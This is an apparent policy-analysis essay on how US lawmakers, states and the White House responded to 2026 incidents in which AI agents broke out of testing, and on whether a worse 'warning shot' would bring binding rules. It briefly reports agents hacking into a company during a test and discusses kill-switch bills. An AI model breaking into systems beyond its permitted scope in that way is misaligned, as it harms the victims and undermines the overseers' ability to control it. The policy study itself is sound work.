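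These pauses are the clearest case of the incidents causing action. They were fast because a company can stop its own work without anyone else's consent, but it can also restart whenever it likes. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a coordinated slowdown (bdnews24, 2026), presumably because pausing alone would put a company at a disadvantage. By December the companies were still pressing ahead with more advanced models, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

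### Two bills in two days

The AI Kill Switch Act would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require the largest AI developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The department could order a shutdown or slowdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the bill. The bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

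The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, the incident that drew attention to it. The bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors may have written most of the text before 21 July, or written it too fast to fit what happened.

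The Stop Rogue AI Act would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, a year after enactment to publish security standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most of these organisations (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it appeared, the standards could have arrived as late as September 2027, more than a year after OpenAI's disclosure.

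In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a Semafor report that his departure was the main motive for Senate talks between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. The report relies on unnamed sources who knew about the talks and believed that the resulting bill was the only realistic chance of an AI safety law before the congressional elections on 3 November.

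Coxon's resignation was a public and personal warning. It did no harm and revealed no new capability, but it came when senators had already spent seven weeks hearing about rogue agents. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress that week for mandatory national rules.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 14 September Senate negotiators had a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Two days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window before the elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold that a broad AI bill was certainly impossible before the elections and probably impossible in the weeks after them. He wanted unanimous consent for a narrower bill under which companies would control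 their own kill switches. No such law had passed by December.

### Why agreement on a law did not produce one

Many of the people who could block a federal law said they wanted one, but they disagreed about whether it should override state laws, known as pre-emption. OpenAI asked for a federal law, senators from both parties drafted one, and in an Associated Press poll in September 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

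Companies want a single set of national AI rules, while states want to keep the power to go further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House draft of June 2026 would have frozen state rules for three years, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Senate draft of September would also have overridden state laws.

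In Alesina and Drazen's framework, the Hugging Face incident made waiting more harmful but did not reduce the difference between winning and losing, so each side could still hope the other would give in.

Republicans were also split. At a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, called for a law that would make AI companies liable for reckless design. Most of the other Republicans stressed the need to stay ahead of China (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

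### States pass laws that start later

California enacted two laws within eight weeks of the disclosure. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new advanced models by 1 January 2028. The other requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. These deadlines fall about seventeen and twenty-nine months after the incident, so if California meets them, the first law would pass the 24-month test and the second the 36-month test. Neither law requires a kill switch, unlike an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

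Neither law began with the Hugging Face breach. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025 and would probably have finished them in 2026 anyway. New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act before the breach, but its dates are even more misleading. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, less than six months after the breach, so it could be miscounted as a fast response.

States can also retreat from AI regulation. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law against bias in automated decisions with one based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Utah's Senate let an AI safety bill die after the White House wrote in February that it was "categorically opposed". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia,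 plans to bring it back.

### The White House chooses promises

On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a review by a board committee. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

He also signed two executive orders that day, which do bind federal agencies. One tells them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the other improves a government website, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The first order imposes no duties on companies. But it started a sixty-day process to draft a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

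The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Biden's White House took almost eight months after ChatGPT's release to obtain similar promises from seven companies. On 3 December the White House added deadlines to the accord. The signers agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Deadlines make it easier to see who has failed to comply, and promises like these can gradually shape what courts regard as reasonable conduct, but the companies face no penalty for missing the dates.

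The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. When it started work, it told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 18 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton that defences were "not keeping pace" with AI's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. They asked for security standards for autonomous agents and faster work on defensive tools. They had already written in October to ask for a national strategy, so they evidently had not seen one by then.

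The administration's dealings with China followed a similar course. The incident channel and dialogue that came out of Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping may help in an emergency, but they are not binding.

### What the elections changed

In the elections of 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll for NBC, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

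The 56 per cent figure is weaker support for AI safety rules than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their use of electricity and water. Voters also passed more than forty local and state measures to restrict data centres. Someone who voted because of an electricity bill would count towards the 56 per cent.

The new majority cannot pass a law alone. Ending a filibuster, prolonged debate that delays a vote, takes 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected.

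More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to inform Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The caucus has no power to make rules.

The bills have become stronger. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

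*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her revision with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government testers inside companies and could limit how fast their models' abilities grow.

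Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it on 3 January 2027, the day the new members arrive, and Trump signed it at once, those provisions would start in July 2028, almost two years after the Hugging Face disclosure. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately after enactment and could meet the twelve-month test. The Kill Switch Act would give DHS 90 days to write its rules, so it would have to be enacted by about 22 April 2027 for the rules to be ready within a year of the disclosure, assuming DHS met its deadline.

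By 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no binding law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. The Associated Press reported that day that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Proposals ranged from incident reports to a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. In mid-April 2023, 136 days after ChatGPT's release, Britain had not yet announced its taskforce, and Italy's order was the only action in the table above that existed. Congress has until 21 July 2027 to meet the twelve-month test.

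### Work that had already begun

Most government activity after 21 July 2026 continued earlier work. On 2 June, Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this order, signed seven weeks before the incident, as the big change in his position. The order was voluntary and gave officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Illinois legislators had just passed a bill on advanced models, and on 4 June, after months of negotiation, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act.

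The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft. Trahan's office's summary of the bill is in a file dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, and the bill's text is time-stamped the following morning. The post *Congress moves at tech pace*, written by someone who had not expected the bill so soon, calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress. The disclosure may have determined the day the sponsors introduced the bill, but it can't explain the contents, because a bill of that kind can't be written overnight.

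LawAI reports that an earlier event, the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyber attacks, persuaded Trahan to support the June draft. The announcement revealed a dangerous ability before anyone had seen it cause an accident, so it was more like a test result than a disaster.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies may not have been a response to the agent breaches. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) presents it as part of the pressure that followed the breaches, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If Axios is right, the breaches did not start the investigation, though they may have made it more urgent.

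The incidents probably sped up the writing of bills and made them harsher, as shocks did with older drafts in 1933 and 1938. Lawmakers' willingness to let state laws stand may owe more to the elections, since Trahan's revision and the two newer bills all came after 3 November. A majority that expects to write the law in January has little reason to accept worse terms before then.

### Eighteen days for a chip rule

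Export controls on AI chips moved much faster. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chip company Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She also had a close relationship with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who told Congress he had not known she might be an intelligence asset.

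On 16 November, 18 days after the story, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them. No response to the Hugging Face incident had put new legal limits on companies so quickly.

The scandal might count as an acute shock, because Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned on 12 November. But the rule was prompted by worry about Chinese access to chips and did nothing for Nvidia's shareholders. Commerce also already knew about the problem, since its agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The story seems to have removed the reasons for leaving the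 matter alone, particularly as House Democrats were now investigating the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

Congress was slower here too. Leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and several drafts were ready, but none had become law by 4 December. Commerce could move faster because existing law already let it restrict exports, and officials could name the companies and count the chips. The department has no comparable, clearly established power to stop the release of a dangerous model, and Congress would have to pass one of the three new bills to provide it.

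## Would waiting for a worse AI event work?

The agent breaches of July 2026 did little harm, so they are a poor guide to what governments would do after an AI disaster that killed thousands of people. Some policy researchers expect such a disaster to lead to binding rules, which warnings have not done. Others doubt that a survivable disaster would come before an unsurvivable one, that people would blame AI for it, or that governments would adopt rules in time.

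### The case for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress towards global AI rules may become politically possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging, because major powers are rivals, international institutions are weak and private companies control much of what matters. They do not claim that a crisis is desirable, and they want governments to prepare now so that they respond well later.

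Their example of a useful crisis is the 2008 financial crash. Chatham House lists four conditions that it met: the harm hit all major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, institutions already existed to handle it, and a few officials had the authority to act. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulators. Regulators now score the largest banks, and any bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. AI policy has no such automatic trigger. But reform took time even after 2008, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed.

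The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a smaller effect. The malicious program locked files and demanded payment, and it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber attacks, but hardly any international rules followed, which Chatham House attributes to no institution having jurisdiction.

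COVID-19 did far more damage but, in Chatham House's view, led to few lasting international arrangements. People disputed where the virus came from, distrusted experts and blamed other countries. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, the major powers suffer equally, the field has respected experts, and international bodies already work in it.

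These conditions are plausible, but three cases can't establish them. Only 2008 led to strong international rules, so any feature of 2008 that COVID-19 lacked would fit the evidence equally well. 2008 also fits the conditions less well than the paper suggests, since no Canadian bank failed and economists still argue about the causes.

An AI disaster might meet few of these conditions. If attackers used AI to shut down the American power grid, China would not suffer equally, and Washington might well suspect Beijing. Several countries have AI safety institutes with expert staff, but most cannot order a company to do anything.

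Chatham House would answer that this is why governments should prepare. It recommends drafting treaties in advance, with the main obligations settled and other parts left adjustable. It also wants emergency powers that start automatically under predefined conditions, with courts able to check their use. Its example of a ready draft is an American-led proposal to phase down HFCs, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Officials had the text years before governments adopted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol in Kigali in 2016. The example supports drafting early, but no disaster preceded Kigali, so it is also slight evidence that a prepared treaty can succeed without one.

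### What the disaster would have to look like

A disaster would have to meet several conditions before it led governments to restrain AI development. It would have to happen while governments could still act. Its effects would have to be sudden and surprising, and people would have to feel them. People would also have to blame AI and want companies to slow down instead of building better AI for protection.

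If a disaster had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of these six conditions, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 12 per cent chance of meeting all six (0.7⁶). The real chance could be much higher, because a very severe event would probably meet several of them together. But a disaster that meets most of the conditions can still fail to meet one.

A pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus would be sudden and frightening, but it might be impossible to show that AI was involved. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, and a virus may carry no trace of the software that helped design it. A company's records might reveal a suspicious user, but only if the company kept them and the attacker did not use a model that anyone can download. Even with proof, many people would want more AI to help find vaccines.

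Military uses of AI are more likely to lack the suddenness of an acute shock. Armed forces adopt AI in small steps, often in secret, so each new weapon looks much like the last. Armies that benefit from AI want more of it, and so do their rivals. Robots that replace soldiers in dangerous jobs can also save lives on the side that uses them. Armed robots controlling a crowd in a rich democracy might cause real outrage, but people could blame the police or the robot's manufacturer rather than AI developers.

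An attack on infrastructure would be hard to ignore. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. Twenty days after the attack, the federal agency responsible for pipeline security ordered operators to report cyber attacks to the government. The response was fast and binding, but it imposed duties on the pipeline companies. After an attack that used AI, governments might again order the victims to defend themselves better, perhaps with AI.

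*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more basic objection. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence, argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and companies could say it had nothing to do with superintelligence. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a weapon, its developer might even argue that a smarter chatbot would have seen through the trick.

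The strongest reply is that ability and judgement need not improve together. A system might be good at hacking and bad at estimating its chances of getting away with it, and there may be many such systems before one succeeds. The July breaches fit this, since the agents broke into a company and people found out. This makes visible incidents likely, but it doesn't guarantee that any will be serious enough to change policy.

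### People have to know what they are looking at

A shock doesn't by itself make people agree on what it means. If an AI system caused deaths in several hospitals, the first reports might blame a power cut or a faulty update, and each hospital's lawyers would have reasons to prefer different explanations. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have stopped following the story. Even when people agree on what happened, they can draw opposite conclusions, as they did after Three Mile Island.

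If Anyone Builds It cites research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory leaks before 2020. Then a pandemic killed millions, and scientists could not rule out a leak as its cause. Yet by August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted worldwide, although the United States was moving to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States then overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to overthrow. A shock can bring about a policy that has little to do with the shock's cause, provided that people in office already want that policy.

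The phrase "warning shot" hides some of this difficulty because people tend to use it for events that convinced them. The claim that a warning shot will convince people is therefore nearly circular. Rodrik made much the same complaint about crises and economic reform. A more useful prediction would specify in advance the event, the people it should persuade and what they would then do. Rosenberg and colleagues came close to this with their forecasting questions, and the typical sceptic expected their view to change only a little.

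The practical advice is therefore similar for people who expect a warning shot and people who don't. Both need to explain the danger, draft laws and find allies in office. But someone who expects a short window for action might avoid alarming claims that would damage their credibility before it opened.

### Fear without a disaster

Another argument is that oil spills and bank failures are poor precedents for AI because they seldom threatened the politicians who had to respond, so those politicians could wait. An AI catastrophe could kill politicians too, so they might treat it like the threat of war once they understood the danger. People who hold this view think leaders need to pay attention, which a near miss or a public statement might achieve without anyone dying first.

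Nuclear weapons are their main precedent. Governments understood what an atomic bomb would mean before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament. But understanding the danger led them to build bombs first. In June 1946, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments could see the threat to themselves, but neither would accept the other's terms, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

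Critics also doubt that abstract predictions will frighten leaders and voters, because beliefs often change after a vivid experience. One possible answer is that fiction could provide that experience. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war in Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. But nobody can show that the film had much influence on the treaty, and four years is slow for a crisis response.

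### Why a larger disaster might not slow a race

Rivals may understand the danger perfectly and still race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, such as the United States and China, competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI that can do all human mental work at superhuman speed. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side *R*. In the simplest version the follower gets none of the prize but suffers the whole catastrophe:

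- Leader's expected result: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*R* − *I*
- Follower's expected result: −(1 − *p*)*R*
- Advantage of leading: *pV* − *I*

Both sides face the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so it cancels out when either side compares leading with following. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost of deploying is 10 and the system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe.

| Loss to each side in a catastrophe (*R*) | Leader's result | Follower's result | Advantage of leading | Result if neither deploys |
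|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | −20 | 50 | 0 |
| 500 | −150 | −200 | 50 | 0 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse does not change the advantage of leading. In the bottom row, both sides expect to lose heavily, but each would still rather lead than follow. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss, and this region grows with *R*.

He concludes that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself, and could speed it up if each side thinks it is the more careful one. If the leader has a 60 per cent chance of success but expects its rival to have only 50 per cent, the advantage of leading is 55 when *R* is 50 and 100 when *R* is 500, so the side most afraid of a catastrophe has the most reason to hurry.

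As the last column of the table shows, the result assumes that the follower's rival has deployed, so the follower can't prevent the catastrophe by holding back. If both sides could hold back and verify that the other was doing so, each would compare the payoff from leading with zero. With these numbers, each would gain by breaking the agreement when *R* is 50 but not when *R* is 500. The threshold is 125, and above it a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier to sustain.

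Tan describes a similar result from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In their model, rivals can settle into cooperation when the harm from AGI going wrong exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race starts, while he models a race already under way. They therefore differ largely on whether a rival's deployment can still be prevented. A disaster that led to credible inspections would bring conditions closer to those in the RAND model.

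A warning shot could also lower *p* by persuading developers that they can't control their systems, though Tan treats it mainly as raising estimates of the damage. In the example, if *p* falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the advantage of leading falls from 50 to 10, and at 10 per cent it disappears. A much larger prize would keep the race going even at 10 per cent. But an accident that revealed poor control should slow the race more than one that revealed only how much damage AI can do.

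Real accidents also don't hurt everyone equally. A company whose system causes one may face lawsuits and lose customers while its rivals gain, so it has its own reason to be cautious. That may help explain the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but a company might behave differently if it thought the winner would take everything.

Tan would use this difference deliberately. He proposes that developers post a deposit before they deploy and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Fully correcting their incentives would take a deposit of twice *R*. He accepts that nobody could post that much, but a smaller deposit would help. He would also guarantee the loser part of the prize. In the example, a 40 per cent share would remove the incentive to deploy too early when *R* is 50, and a share of about 49 per cent would remove it when *R* is 500. On his account, a warning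 shot works only if it is severe enough to make governments impose such terms.

### How far AI could advance during a response

Even if a disaster persuaded governments to move as fast as they did in earlier cases, AI would keep improving while they negotiated. If the length of tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic reported in 2026, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) in *m* months. The last column starts with a model that succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks.

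| Response | Time | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | 16-hour tasks become (4-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the adoption of two conventions | 5 months | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | 38 hours, about a working week |
| The twelve-month limit for fast action | 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 128 hours, about three working weeks |
| Ozone-hole paper to the adoption of the Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 128 times | 11 times | 2,048 hours, about a working year |

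Task length is a poor guide to danger, and METR could not confirm the larger figures with its current tests. The trend could also break if money, chips or electricity ran short, or if companies stopped work after the disaster.

The calculation is more useful as a warning about comparing AI with nuclear reactors or CFCs. Reactors barely changed in the five months after Chernobyl, and CFCs did not change between 1985 and 1987, so governments could negotiate slowly and still end up with rules that fit the original problem. AI rules that fix a capability or a list of models could be out of date by the time they take effect. A duty to report incidents, or a regulator's power to block a release, would stay useful longer.

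Whether a response comes in time also depends on how long before a catastrophe the warning arrives. Nobody knows how long that gap would be, and it could be zero. If it were 18 months, a response as fast as Chernobyl's would come 13 months before the catastrophe, and one that took a year would come six months before. A treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would come ten months too late.

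### What a crisis could not undo

Governments could also lose the practical means to restrain AI while they wait. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how this might happen. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of more capable general AI. His test case is an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computing, gathers large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restricts some research and lets rival states check one another's compliance.

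He concentrates on training because it is much easier to police than the use of a finished model. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. A leading openly available model takes up around one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can delete it but has no known way to prove to a rival that no copies remain.

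Barnett judges how hard each change would be to reverse:

| Change | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| AI companies gain political influence, or states refuse inspections | Yes |
| Chips spread to places nobody tracks, or society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| Researchers find cheaper ways to train models | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

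A disaster might change the top row within weeks. Politicians could stop listening to the companies, and rivals might accept inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties. But researchers would still know how to train models more cheaply, and governments could not recover a model that thousands of people had copied. A crisis changes what governments are willing to do more easily than what they are able to do, and this is the weakest point in any plan to wait.

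More efficient training alone could defeat a slow response. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over 28 months, it would fall by a factor of between 13 and about 14,000, so a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²¹. The fastest rate is probably too fast to last, but even the slowest would leave a limit of 10²⁶ far too high.

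Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and takes this as a reason to act early. A sceptic can reply that the same argument would justify acting in any year, whatever the evidence. This reply has some force against an immediate halt, which would sacrifice a lot if the danger turned out to be small. It has less force against measures that keep a halt possible and require little sacrifice.

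His argument also matters less to people who want milder rules. Barnett notes that chip monitoring may be of little direct use to a system based on legal liability or company reports, and governments could adopt either after a disaster without finding every chip. The closing window is mainly a problem for people who think governments may one day need to stop AI development altogether.

For now, Barnett recommends much less than that. Governments would track existing chips, exchange information with rivals, keep advanced chip-making in few countries and make developers report on their models' abilities. They would also pay for research into monitoring and could require new chips to report their location. He expects the cost to be fairly small, and a politician who doubts the danger could agree without promising to halt anything. Chip makers and their customers would have more reason to object,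 since he wants a location check that can't be switched off.
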